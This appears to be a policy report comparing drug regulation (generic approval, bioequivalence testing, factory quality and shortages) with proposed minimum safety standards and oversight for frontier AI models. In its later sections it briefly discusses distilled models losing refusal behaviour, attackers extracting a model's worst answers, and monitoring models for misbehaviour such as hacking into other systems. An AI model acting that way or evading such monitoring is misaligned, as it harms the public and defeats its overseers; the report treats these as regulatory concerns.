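The next change followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a drug caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve the drug for American sale. In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which made companies prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The 1938 law had required only safety. The amendments also gave the FDA control over tests on people and over advertising claims, and ended automatic approval.

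### How the 1984 law let copies in

A generic is a copy of an existing medicine with the same active ingredient. Until 1984, American law had no separate procedure for approving generics, so a company that wanted to sell one had to show again that the drug was safe and effective. Some companies could cite published studies, but others would have had to run their own trials. Some important drugs had no generic versions even after their patents expired, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hatch-Waxman Act* (2016).

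The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 let generic makers rely on the safety and effectiveness data of the originator, the company that first developed the drug. They only had to prove that their copy was bioequivalent, meaning that it delivers the same drug into the blood at the same rate and in the same amount, and they could start the testing before the patent expired. In return, originators got longer patents and a period of exclusivity.

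A patent lasts 20 years from the date the patent application is filed, but a company may spend many of those years testing the drug. The act extends the patent by half the time between the start of human testing and the application for approval, plus all the time the FDA takes to decide. If testing takes four years and the FDA takes two, the extension is four years. The extension cannot exceed five years or leave more than 14 years of patent life after approval.

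The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Pricing and the Law* explains that data exclusivity bars other companies from relying on the originator's clinical data for a fixed period. It applies even to a drug with no patent. A drug with a new active ingredient gets five years, or four if a generic company challenges a patent, and an existing drug can get three years for a use supported by new clinical studies. A separate rule for rare diseases stops the FDA from approving another company's version of the drug for the same disease for seven years.

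Once a drug exists, its maker would keep supplying it for little more than the cost of manufacture, so most of the price while it is protected from copies is rent. Companies fund trials because they expect to earn that rent. In a hypothetical case, trials cost $600 million, and the drug earns $200 million a year until copies arrive and almost nothing afterwards. The company would run the trials if it expected five years of protection, which would bring in $1 billion, but not if it expected one, which would bring in $200 million.

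Congress also uses exclusivity to encourage safety research. A company that studies its drug in children at the government's request gets six extra months of protection, even if the study fails to show that the drug is safe and effective for them. Because the reward is for doing the study, the company has less reason to fear a bad result.

Some originators extended their time without generic competition by paying generic makers to delay their copies. Generic makers also complained that other originators refused to sell them the samples they needed for the equivalence test.

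### The 80–125% test

The FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) sets out the usual study, in which "ANDA" means an application to sell a generic:

1. Healthy adults take one dose of either the generic or the original, in random order. After the first drug has left their bodies, they take the other.
2. Staff draw 12 to 18 blood samples from each person for each dose.
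3. The samples show the highest concentration of the drug in the blood and the total exposure over time.
4. For both measures, the company divides the average for the generic by the average for the original, and calculates a 90% confidence interval, the range of ratios that fits the data.
5. The generic passes if the whole interval lies between 80% and 125% for both measures.

The 80% and 125% limits are symmetrical as ratios. If one product delivers 80% as much of the drug as another, the second delivers 125% as much as the first, so it doesn't matter which one the company treats as the original.

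To pass, a generic needs an average exposure close to the original's and enough volunteers to measure it precisely. A generic whose average exposure is 95% of the original's, with an interval from 88% to 103%, passes. One with an average of 90% and an interval from 79% to 103% fails, although its average is well inside the limits. The rule therefore doesn't let a generic contain 20% too little of the drug. The FDA recommends a stricter analysis for drugs where a small change in dose can be dangerous. Companies must also submit their failed studies of the same formulation, so they can't repeat the test until one passes by chance and report only that one.

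This short study can replace years of trials because the originator's trials have already shown how a given amount of the drug in the blood affects patients.

### How far prices fall

In *Generic Competition and Drug Prices*, Conrad and Lutter (2019) studied 181 American drug products that first faced generic competition between 2015 and 2017. They compared the average price of the generics with the price of the brand-name drug in the three months before the first generic arrived. They used both the average prices that manufacturers report to the government, which reflect many discounts, and the invoice prices that pharmacies pay.

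| Companies making the generic | Median price, manufacturers' data (original = 100) | Median price, pharmacy invoices (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 70 |
| 2 | 47 | 56 |
| 3 | 32 | 45 |
| 4 | 21 | 27 |
| 5 | 14 | 15 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 or more | 1 | 2 |

Large markets attract more companies, so some of this pattern may reflect market size rather than competition. The figures also leave out hospital sales and some rebates, and more than 60% of the monthly observations had only one or two generic makers. *Analysis of New Generic Markets* (2025), from ASPE, the US health department's policy office, found smaller falls in Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. Three years after the first generic arrived, prices had fallen by 20% with about three competitors and by 70% to 80% with ten or more.

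Every generic in these figures had FDA approval, so a strict standard does not keep prices up if many companies can meet it. An AI safety standard that most developers could meet would likewise do little to keep frontier prices up. With prices at a few cents a pill, some manufacturers have also let their factories deteriorate, so approval doesn't guarantee a product's quality years later.

### New drugs after 1962

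The 1962 law may have deprived patients of drugs that companies would otherwise have developed. Grabowski and colleagues count 233 new active drug ingredients introduced in the United States from 1957 to 1961, 93 from 1962 to 1966, and 76 from 1967 to 1971.

The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) tried to measure how much of this fall the law had caused. He estimated from 1948 to 1962 data how demand, such as the number of prescriptions, affected the number of new drugs. He then predicted how many drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the law, and attributed the entire shortfall to the law. A drop in ineffective drugs could not explain the shortfall, because expert assessments suggested that less than 10% of new drugs had been ineffective both before and after 1962. Peltzman concluded that consumers lost far more than they gained, according to a 1985 article from the Cato Institute, a think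 tank that favours less regulation.

Grabowski and colleagues object that Peltzman's method attributes to the law the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. Thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious. Better science had led to longer and more expensive safety tests, which companies might have run anyway. Researchers may also have used up the easiest discoveries. Martin Baily had earlier tried to allow for that last possibility, and his results still implied that the law had made each new drug almost four times as expensive to develop. But when Grabowski and colleagues added five years of data, Baily's measure of dwindling opportunities no longer had a detectable effect, so his method had not reliably separated the effect of the law from that of dwindling opportunities.

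Britain offers a better comparison because its companies faced the same science and the same thalidomide scare. From 1963, Britain reviewed the safety of new drugs before sale, but it did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. Grabowski and colleagues found no statistically significant fall in the productivity of British drug research when the safety reviews began. One of their estimates showed a drop of about 30%, but with only eleven years of data, that could easily be due to chance.

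This matters for AI because most proposed floors would test whether a model is dangerous, as the 1938 law did for drugs, and not whether it does its job well. American companies introduced those 233 drugs under the 1938 safety rule. The British result also suggests that requiring a safety review reduces innovation less than requiring proof of effectiveness, although the evidence is thin and the American reviews of the 1950s were much less demanding than what an AI floor might require.

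The American rules mainly hurt small companies. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, also used Britain for comparison and found that FDA rules severely reduced the research productivity of smaller American firms. The largest firms lost only a little productivity and seem to have gained overall, because they faced less competition and sold more. Salop and Scheffman had described this effect in theory.

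Making generic copies easier to sell can also reduce innovation, because the original drug makers have less time to earn monopoly profits. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, studied a 2017 law after which more generics entered the market and prices fell. He estimates that consumers gained more from cheaper drugs than they lost from reduced innovation. He also points out that patients who can't get an approved drug may turn to unsafe or useless treatments that the FDA doesn't control.

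### Chile adds a floor to an existing market

Chile provides evidence of what happens when a government imposes an equivalence test on copies already on sale. The United States doesn't, because its generics industry developed with the test in place. Chile's unbranded generics, which are sold under the name of the ingredient, cost a sixth as much as branded generics and a tenth as much as original drugs, but made up less than 30% of sales. The government thought patients distrusted them and began to require proof of bioequivalence. In 2012 the head of the national drug agency said, "We have no doubts that drug prices will decrease".

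*Quality Regulation and Competition* (Atal, Cuesta and Sæthre, 2022) found that the rule reduced the number of drugs on sale by 21% and raised the average price paid by 13%. The study covered 115 markets, each for one active ingredient, between 2010 and 2017. The rule took effect at different times for different drugs, partly because the regulator enforced it when each product's five-year licence came up for renewal, so the study could compare markets where it already applied with markets where it did not.

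The test cost $48,000 to $240,000 per drug, while the median drug earned about $99,000 a year from pharmacy sales. More than a third earned less than the cheapest test cost. The number of drugs fell by 30% in smaller markets, where prices rose by 26%, and by 13% in larger markets, where companies could spread the cost over more sales.

Total sales did not change measurably. Generics that had passed the test took market share from those that had not, but original drugs and unbranded generics as groups gained little or no share. Most of the price rise came from unbranded generics, the cheapest products, while the prices of original drugs, the most expensive, did not change significantly. Chile's experience therefore weakens the case that a minimum standard would restore leading firms' margins.

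Patients may still have been better off. Atal and colleagues used an economic model of the market to estimate that a third of unbranded generics had been below the standard before the reform. Removing them made patients more willing to buy the rest. After allowing for higher prices and fewer products, total welfare rose by $35 million to $63 million a year, or 3.4% to 5.1%. Atal and colleagues inferred these figures from how companies and patients behaved and did not test the pills. Drug recalls and reported side effects did not change, but those mostly measure safety, and the new rule was about whether the drugs worked.

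Atal and colleagues also modelled other rules. If Chile had labelled the drugs that passed instead of banning the rest, fewer unbranded generics would have left, prices would have risen less, and consumers would have gained about as much. The ban was still better overall because companies spent less on entering the market and on testing. Subsidizing the test would have offset much of the loss of competition, especially in small markets.

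### Why a distilled model is not a generic

A distilled model, trained on a stronger model's outputs, resembles a generic because its maker also benefits from another company's investment. But unlike a generic, which contains the same active ingredient as the original drug, a distilled model has its own parameters. Suppose a company trains a model on a million answers that a frontier model gave to coding and mathematics questions. The new model may become good at coding without training on any examples of the original refusing to help with a weapon. It also lacks any filter that the frontier developer runs on its own servers. The original's safety tests are therefore weak evidence that the copy is safe.

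It would be hard to design an equivalence test showing that a low-cost AI model is as safe as a frontier model. Bioequivalence tests compare how much of each drug reaches the blood on average, and a patient's response depends mainly on that amount. But an AI model's safety depends on the worst answer that a determined attacker can get out of it. Two models could each refuse 99% of dangerous requests and differ completely on the remaining 1%. Like a generic drug maker before 1984, a low-cost developer would therefore have to run the full set of safety tests itself.

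A company hosting an unmodified copy of an open-weight model can show that its file is identical to the developer's, which is better proof of equivalence than the blood tests used for generic drugs. A law could let such companies rely on the developer's safety results, provided they run any safeguards those results depend on. Anyone who retrained the model would lose that right, just as a Chilean drug maker needs a new certificate after changing a drug's formula or production method.

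AI also has no agreed period of exclusivity. Frontier developers forbid distillation in their terms of service, but no law sets how long the ban should last. Five years would be too long for products that developers replace within months. A shorter period would be hard to enforce, because the FDA enforces data exclusivity by refusing to approve copies, and AI has no approval system.

### An FDA for AI?

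In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, asked whether the agency's methods suit frontier models. They define approval regulation as a government licence that depends on the results of required experiments. They argue that simply copying this system would fit AI badly. Regulators would struggle to define the product, which may change with each update or each application built on it. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some harms. A failure could spread beyond the system where it began, and several companies may share responsibility for a single product. Carpenter and Ezell recommend learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests.

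*Certified Safe*, published the same year, is more optimistic and bases most of its design on how new aircraft types are approved. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on requirements for that model and an experiment to check each one. The regulator would allow release only if the model met every requirement, and would set conditions for its use afterwards. This deals with some of Carpenter and Ezell's objections, because each model would get its own requirements and the rules would cover development as well as sale.

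But according to the proposal, regulators don't yet have a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments for each one, whereas chemists in 1937 knew how to detect a poison and Massengill hadn't looked for one. A threshold for computing power could also miss cheap models, since a developer that trains a model on a stronger model's answers may need much less computing power to reach a similar level.

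Approval can favour large companies even if officials are honest. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* examined 766 drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. Large firms got quicker decisions mainly because officials knew them from earlier applications and because the agency favoured the first drugs for a disease, which patients were pressing it to approve. An AI agency would likewise be familiar with OpenAI and Anthropic long before a newcomer applied.

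### Two separate instruments

In medicine, approval sets the floor and exclusivity provides the rent. Removing either one leaves a different problem.

| | Copies must wait | Copies can enter at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval required** | The originator pays for trials and earns the money back | Few companies will pay for trials that rivals can use free |
| **No approval required** | The originator earns its rent whether or not the drug is safe | Drugs are cheap, and buyers can't tell which are safe |

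Minimum safety standards for AI would serve the same purpose as drug approval, but the history of generics gives no reason to think they would keep frontier prices high or fund research. To protect developers' margins as well, legislators would need a separate, time-limited measure. They could reserve it for developers that publish thorough safety tests, just as Congress gave extra protection to companies that studied their drugs in children. But the measure would benefit developers only in markets where officials could keep out low-cost copies.

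## Drug manufacturing quality when prices collapse

A generic drug can pass the FDA's approval test and still come from a factory that deteriorates as the drug's price falls, and neither pharmacists nor patients can detect the problem by looking at the drug. Generics are therefore the closest known case of what supporters of minimum AI safety standards fear from price competition. They also show how well an existing legal minimum works when prices fall.

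### Rules for factories

The 1962 drug law also required companies to follow "current good manufacturing practice". These rules cover raw materials, equipment, buildings, production, laboratory tests, packaging and the company's own system for catching mistakes. A factory must test each batch, keep accurate records and investigate any result outside the limits.

The rules govern the manufacturing process because tests of the finished product miss too many defects. Testing a vial uses it up, so a factory can test only a sample. If one vial in 1,000 contains bacteria, a test of 20 vials will miss the contamination 98% of the time.

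FDA inspectors visit factories and classify each one as needing no action, voluntary action or official action. If a factory needs official action, the agency can publish a warning letter, delay new approvals or block imports.

The FDA's catalogue lists 4,619 drug factories worldwide, 41% of them in the United States, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The agency carried out more than 1,300 drug quality inspections in fiscal year 2019, and the number was still well below that in 2024, according to FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time*. Even at the 2019 pace, inspecting every factory once would take about three and a half years. Ivy Sweeney, a senior FDA inspection official, said the agency can't manage routine visits every two years because it concentrates on the riskiest plants, RAPS reports.

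### Why a better factory earns nothing extra

In 2011, 251 drugs ran short in the United States, and 73% of them were sterile injectables, medicines that staff give by needle and that must be free of germs. Two FDA officials, Woodcock and Wosinska (2013), in *Economic and Technological Drivers of Generic Sterile Injectable Drug Shortages*, traced the problem to buyers' inability to see and reward quality. Their explanation runs as follows:

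1. A hospital can compare the prices of two approved versions of a drug, but not the condition of the factories.
2. A company that spends more on maintenance can't charge more, so each company keeps its costs down.
3. Equipment ages until a production line fails or someone finds contamination, and the company stops production.
4. Few rivals have spare capacity, so the drug runs short.

Suppose careful production adds 20 cents to the cost of a vial and saves the hospital 50 cents in disruption. The manufacturer and the hospital would both gain from a price 30 cents higher, but a careless company could charge the same extra 30 cents without spending anything on quality. Hospitals that cannot tell the two companies apart therefore will not pay either of them extra.

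Woodcock and Wosinska add that the FDA further weakens the incentive to maintain quality. When a drug has few makers, closing a bad factory may leave patients without treatment, so the agency sometimes tolerates problems it would otherwise punish. Companies that expect this have less reason to stay well above the minimum standard.

*Drug Shortages* (2019), a report by a federal task force led by the FDA, described manufacturing rules as a minimum threshold. It found that inspectors look for violations but don't measure how far a factory exceeds the rules. Buyers rarely know which factory made a drug. Four purchasing groups, which negotiate for many hospitals, handled about 90% of the market for medical supplies. Some of their contracts let them drop a manufacturer as soon as a rival offers a lower price, and penalties for failing to deliver are generally weak. Modernising a factory can cost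 more than $100 million.

FDA economists examined 163 drugs that ran short between 2013 and 2017. The typical drug had been on the market for almost 35 years, and 62% ran short after manufacturing or quality problems. The economists concluded that the makers of 86 of the drugs might have had too little financial reason to keep up production. They compared these drugs with similar ones that did not run short.

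| Before the shortage | 86 drugs that ran short | Similar drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Change in revenue per year | −12.9% | −3.3% |
| Change in price per year | −2.5% | +2.9% |
| Drug's share of its company's revenue | 0.16% | 0.34% |
| Factory's share of its company's revenue | 2.6% | 5.8% |

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists appear to have grouped the drugs partly by whether their revenues and prices were falling. The other 77 drugs ran short without such a fall. Prices also fell gradually before the shortages, by 2.5% a year, or about 12% over five years. The figures fit a slow loss of interest in old, unprofitable products better than a sudden price war.

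The market also failed to correct itself. Only 18% of the drugs had a price rise of 50% or more that lasted six months, and supply returned to its earlier level for only 30%. On average, three other companies held approval for each drug but chose not to sell it. Since they already had approval, low expected profits probably kept them out.

Shortages are an imperfect measure of quality because they include only the quality failures that somebody caught. Each time a company stopped production because of contamination, the rules had protected patients from a bad drug. Many shortages also have other causes, and later FDA slides attribute 42% of shortages to quality issues or manufacturing delays and 32% to rising demand.

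A large cut in 2005 to what Medicare paid for many injected drugs provides better evidence that margins matter. The economist Ali Yurukoglu found that manufacturers had more capacity, and shortages were less likely, when margins were higher. He concluded that the earlier, generous payments had encouraged companies to prevent shortages through maintenance, extra capacity or entry into the market. But he could not determine whether the benefit to the public outweighed the cost of the higher payments.

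### Four failures and who found them

Heparin is a blood thinner made from pig intestines. In 2007 and 2008, American patients who received heparin sold by Baxter had severe allergic reactions, and the FDA counted as many as 81 deaths that might be connected. The active ingredient came from a plant in Changzhou, China, and contained a chemically altered substance that reportedly cost about a hundredth as much as heparin. The substance passed the standard purity tests because it behaved like heparin. The FDA had approved the supplier without inspecting the plant, after confusing it with another that had a similar name.

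In 2005, Dinesh Thakur, an employee who had helped investigate Ranbaxy's records, reported that the company, then one of India's largest drug makers, had deceived the FDA with false data. In 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company agreed to pay $500 million. The subsidiary admitted selling substandard drugs from two Indian factories and giving the FDA false dates for tests of how long its drugs lasted. Technicians had run some of these tests days apart instead of months apart. By 2018 the company no longer existed (Counterview, 2025).

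In November 2011 the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai changed how it made the active ingredient in valsartan, a common blood pressure drug. According to an FDA warning letter, the company intended to increase yield and lower costs. The new process created NDMA, a probable carcinogen that standard tests did not look for. A customer's laboratory noticed an unexplained signal in June 2018, and recalls began the next month. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose every day for four years, one additional person would develop cancer.

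In November 2022, FDA inspectors found bags of shredded records at an Intas factory in India that made about half of the US supply of cisplatin, a cheap and widely used cancer drug. One employee allegedly poured acid on documents, according to a University of Delaware report on a lecture by John Gray, who studies drug manufacturing. Intas stopped production, and the FDA declared a shortage in February 2023. Of 27 large American cancer centres surveyed that spring, 70% were short of cisplatin and 93% of carboplatin, a related drug. The FDA allowed imports of an unapproved Chinese version, and the cisplatin shortage lasted until June 2024.

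| Case | What went wrong | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Heparin, 2007–08 | Cheap substitute in the ingredient | Hospitals treating sick patients |
| Ranbaxy, 2005–13 | Falsified test data | An employee |
| Valsartan, 2018 | Cheaper process created an impurity | A customer's laboratory |
| Intas, 2022–23 | Destroyed records | FDA inspectors |

All four companies were subject to American manufacturing rules, but inspectors uncovered only the last case. Cost-cutting is a likely motive in the heparin case and a documented one in the valsartan case. Ranbaxy fits the argument less well because the first generic maker to challenge a patent can win 180 days without competition from other generics, so a company may fake data to file early as well as to cut costs. Four scandals also can't show how common bad factories are.

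### Where generics are made and who gets hurt

Noh, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal*, tried to measure the problem across the market. The FDA treats the location of factories as confidential, so they used a public database of drug labels to work out which plant made each drug. They matched 2,443 drugs made in the United States and in emerging economies by active ingredient, form (such as a tablet) and method of delivery. Indian factories made 93% of the drugs from emerging economies. They then counted reports to the FDA of severe harm, meaning hospitalisation, disability or death.

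The Indian versions had 54% more of these reports than the matching American versions, after adjusting for sales volume and other factors, according to the Kelley School of Business at Indiana University, where one of the researchers works. Older drugs, whose prices had fallen furthest, accounted for the difference, which supports the idea that thin margins lead companies to cut corners.

The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, an industry group, objected in a statement quoted by ThePrint that the reports can't prove a drug caused the harm, that people don't report every case, and that nobody knows how many patients took each product. The adjustment for sales partly answers the last point. George Ball (2025), in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, defended the study he co-wrote by arguing that random errors in the reports would hide a difference between countries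 and could not create one.

That defence works only if the errors are random. In Ball's experiments, described in the same testimony, consumers and pharmacists strongly preferred American drugs to Indian ones when labels showed the country. Doctors or patients with the same preference might report side effects more readily for a drug they knew was Indian. Labels do not usually make the country obvious, which limits this bias but does not remove it.

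The 54% figure is also an average. Gray has stressed that India has good manufacturers and the United States has bad ones. Studies comparing patients on generic and brand-name drugs have mostly found similar outcomes, so the worst factories may account for much of the extra harm.

### Inspections without warning

American factories generally get little or no notice of an inspection, while foreign ones used to get weeks or months. Sweeney (2025), in *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*, gives practical reasons for the longer notice, including visas, travel and site access. But a month's notice also gives a factory time to clean up, and dishonest managers time to rewrite its records.

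In a working paper, Ball and colleagues used a pilot programme of surprise FDA visits in India to compare results for the same factories with and without warning. They found that the odds of the worst classification were nearly 250% higher for surprise visits. If 10% of announced visits ended that way, about 28% of surprise visits would. However, the visits took place at different times, and the FDA may have chosen surprise visits when it already suspected trouble.

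In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand surprise inspections abroad. In August 2026, *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*, by Miller and Zeta, two senior FDA officials, reported the results so far. The table adds the number of surprise inspections, calculated from their percentages.

| FDA office | Fiscal year | All inspections | Share without warning | Surprise visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
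| India | 2025 | 139 | 47% | about 65 |
| India | 2026 to date | 76 | 87% | about 66 |
| China | 2025 | 192 | 19% | about 36 |
| China | 2026 to date | 114 | 61% | about 70 |

Surprise visits in China nearly doubled in less than a year. In India, their share of all visits rose mainly because the office made fewer announced ones. Both offices were on course for fewer inspections overall. Surprise visits probably reveal more, but a factory has less to fear when it expects fewer visits.

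The FDA also asks foreign companies for records instead of visiting them. It sent warning letters to two Chinese makers of drug ingredients that refused, according to RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight*.

### Ratings that buyers haven't seen

Woodcock and Wosinska wanted the FDA to give buyers measures of manufacturing quality, similar to restaurant hygiene grades. GaBI Online's *Drug shortages linked to quality control costs* reports that they accepted that the market would still decide how much to pay for quality. The 2019 task force recommended rating factories on "quality management maturity", meaning how consistently a factory goes beyond the rules to prevent problems. Buyers could then pay more for drugs from highly rated factories, or require a good rating in their contracts.

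The FDA assessed nine factories in 2024 and began a second round in September 2025. In February 2026 it invited up to nine more to volunteer (Federal Register, 2026). Three assessors spend up to five days at a factory and score each area of its work. They don't work for the office that enforces the manufacturing rules, so a company can speak more openly. The factory gets its scores and suggestions for improvement, and the FDA checks its progress after about six months.

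Seven years after the task force's recommendation, the FDA was still testing its rating method and had published no ratings. Factories in the worst inspection class can't take part, and participation is voluntary for the rest, so the programme provides little information about the cheapest and most careless ones. Pink Sheet's *Quality Management Maturity Scheme Questioned As US FDA Seeks Testers* reports that industry groups doubt the programme's direction and think newer ways of predicting quality are overtaking it.

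Wosinska, now a researcher at the Brookings Institution, still argues for publishing the ratings (2025). Some evidence suggests that people would use them. Ball and colleagues showed thousands of consumers and pharmacists hypothetical drug labels with star ratings, and both groups preferred a five-star drug from India or China to a three-star one from the United States or Canada. But the participants didn't have to buy the drugs they chose, and hospitals and purchasing groups, not consumers or individual pharmacists, choose the suppliers of injected drugs.

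### Paying hospitals to buy reliable drugs

Hospitals may have little reason to pay more even if they know which factory is better. According to the hospital finance association HFMA, Wosinska told a hearing that shortages cost the average hospital only about $60,000 a year. Halving its shortages would save that hospital about $30,000, too little to justify spending $100,000 more on reliable drugs. Patients bear the delays and weaker treatments but have no say in the contract.

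In *Federal Policies to Address Persistent Generic Drug Shortages*, Wosinska and Frank (2023) proposed rewarding hospitals that act before a shortage begins, helping companies upgrade their factories, and creating a government-funded reserve of important drugs. In a version of the hospital rewards that Wosinska (2023) described to Congress, Medicare would score each hospital on its drug stocks and the reliability of its suppliers, then adjust its payments at the end of the year based on how it compared with other hospitals. She also wanted the FDA to be free to name the company responsible for each shortage.

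A Senate committee drafted a related plan in 2024. According to Word & Brown, an insurance agency, Medicare would pay more to hospitals that signed contracts of at least three years and promised to buy set volumes. Long contracts would stop buyers from dropping a supplier for a slightly lower price, so a manufacturer could expect to recover the cost of new equipment.

Congress had not enacted it by the spring of 2026. Colvill (2026) told senators in January that payment rules still push hospitals towards the lowest short-term price. In March, Duke-Margolis' *Recommended CMS Actions to Support a Reliable and Domestic Supply* (2026) still called for Medicare to change its payments. Medicare has taken one small step since October 2024, paying small independent hospitals extra to keep six months' supply of essential medicines. A stockpile helps a hospital through a shortage, but paying for one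 does not reward careful manufacturers, and hospitals that stock up on a scarce drug can make the shortage worse.

The US Pharmacopeia, which sets drug standards, calculated that the average ongoing drug shortage had lasted more than five years by the end of 2025, up from about three years in 2023, according to IntuitionLabs, a software company. The average also rises when fewer new shortages begin, so the increase does not necessarily mean that supply got worse.

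### What an AI floor would have to do differently

A legal minimum protects quality only where someone enforces it. In Shapiro's formula, the quality premium depends on the cheapest product a firm can get away with selling, which may be much worse than the law allows. For years, regulators made surprise inspections of American drug factories but not of cheaper foreign ones. A minimum AI safety standard would repeat that mistake if regulators tested American developers closely but accepted low-cost rivals' own reports. Testers should also be able to examine a model without telling its developer in advance.

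Even a well-enforced minimum standard gives no one a reason to exceed it. Regulators could publish how far each model exceeds the minimum so that customers could choose to pay careful developers more, but the $60,000 figure suggests that few would.

AI regulators would have some advantages over the FDA. Copies of a model don't vary as batches from a factory do. Withdrawing a dangerous model would rarely leave customers without an alternative, so regulators would have less reason to tolerate violations than the FDA has when one factory supplies half the country. The second advantage would shrink if a few developers held most of the available computing power.

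Harm from AI would probably be harder to trace, however. Patients given contaminated heparin fell ill within minutes of an injection, in hospitals that recorded which product they had received. Victims of an AI-assisted attack would usually have no record of which model the attacker used, so regulators could not rely on victims' reports to expose a careless developer.

### How to test whether paying for quality works

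Medicare could test whether publishing factory ratings or paying more for drugs improves manufacturing quality. It could take 80 old injectable drugs with similar records and assign them at random to four groups of 20. Nothing would change for the first group. For the second, the FDA would publish the ratings of the factories. For the third, Medicare would pay hospitals more for the drug, whoever made it. For the fourth, it would pay more only for drugs from highly rated factories. Drugs made on the same production line would have to go into the same group, since an improvement to the line would affect them all.

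If the third group did as well as the fourth, wider margins would be enough to improve quality. If only the fourth improved, companies would need a reward tied to quality, and simply protecting their profits would waste money. If published ratings alone were enough, the government would not have to pay extra.

Researchers should judge the results by shortages, surprise inspections, and laboratory tests of vials bought from wholesalers. They should also check whether factories improved or hospitals moved their orders to factories that were already good. Either would help patients, but only improved factories would show that the reward changed how companies behave. Upgrading a factory takes years, so the trial would have to run for at least five.

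A similar trial for AI could be faster. A government that buys AI services could pay a bonus for models that beat the legal minimum on hidden safety tests, then check whether the developers competing for its contracts improve more than other developers. New models come out every few months, so the first results could arrive within a year.

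## Whether a floor can be tested and applied to foreign and open-weight models

A safety floor protects careful developers only if it also binds the companies that undercut them. This may be harder for AI regulators than for drug inspectors, because a low-cost rival may have no office in the country and may publish a model that anyone can copy. Most AI rules in force in December 2026 require a developer to write a safety plan and follow it, but do not set a level of safety.

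### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

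*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's law into practice, explains that the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. Because each company decides what its plan contains, a developer that promises little can comply easily.

New York's legislature went further than California in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred releases posing certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has a similar law.

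Neither California nor New York exempts foreign companies, but the computing threshold may exempt them in practice. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. If DeepSeek trained V4 Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters, on 30 trillion tokens (an assumed figure), the main training run took about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly a fortieth of California's threshold, so the efficient design that makes the model cheap would also keep it outside the law's scope.

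*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which shaped SB 53, calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary and says officials should be able to replace the measure as well as the number. The version of RAISE that passed in June 2025 had one alternative measure, which counted a model as frontier if it was distilled from a frontier model using more than $5 million of computing.

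### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also give this label to models trained with fewer operations, based on their abilities or number of users, so it can reach cheap, capable models.

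Developers of these models must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers who publish a model's weights are exempt from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order it to withdraw a model from the European market. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

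The Act does not specify how safe a model must be. Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply, and the code lets each one set its own limits on acceptable risk and justify them to the Commission. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, across American states and other countries, on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

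China sets a pass mark, though mainly for content. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion. Under the accompanying technical standard, a developer draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. Officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

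The questions cover topics such as subversion, discrimination and the infringement of other people's rights, but they do not test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The measures also apply only to services for the public in mainland China. Moonshot must satisfy them to offer Kimi to users in Shanghai, but they do not cover a copy of Kimi running in Ohio.

### The White House accord

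On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of control, described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for misbehaviour such as hacking into other systems.
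2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor checks it independently.
4. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It carries no legal penalty, and none of the Chinese developers that set the lowest prices signed it.

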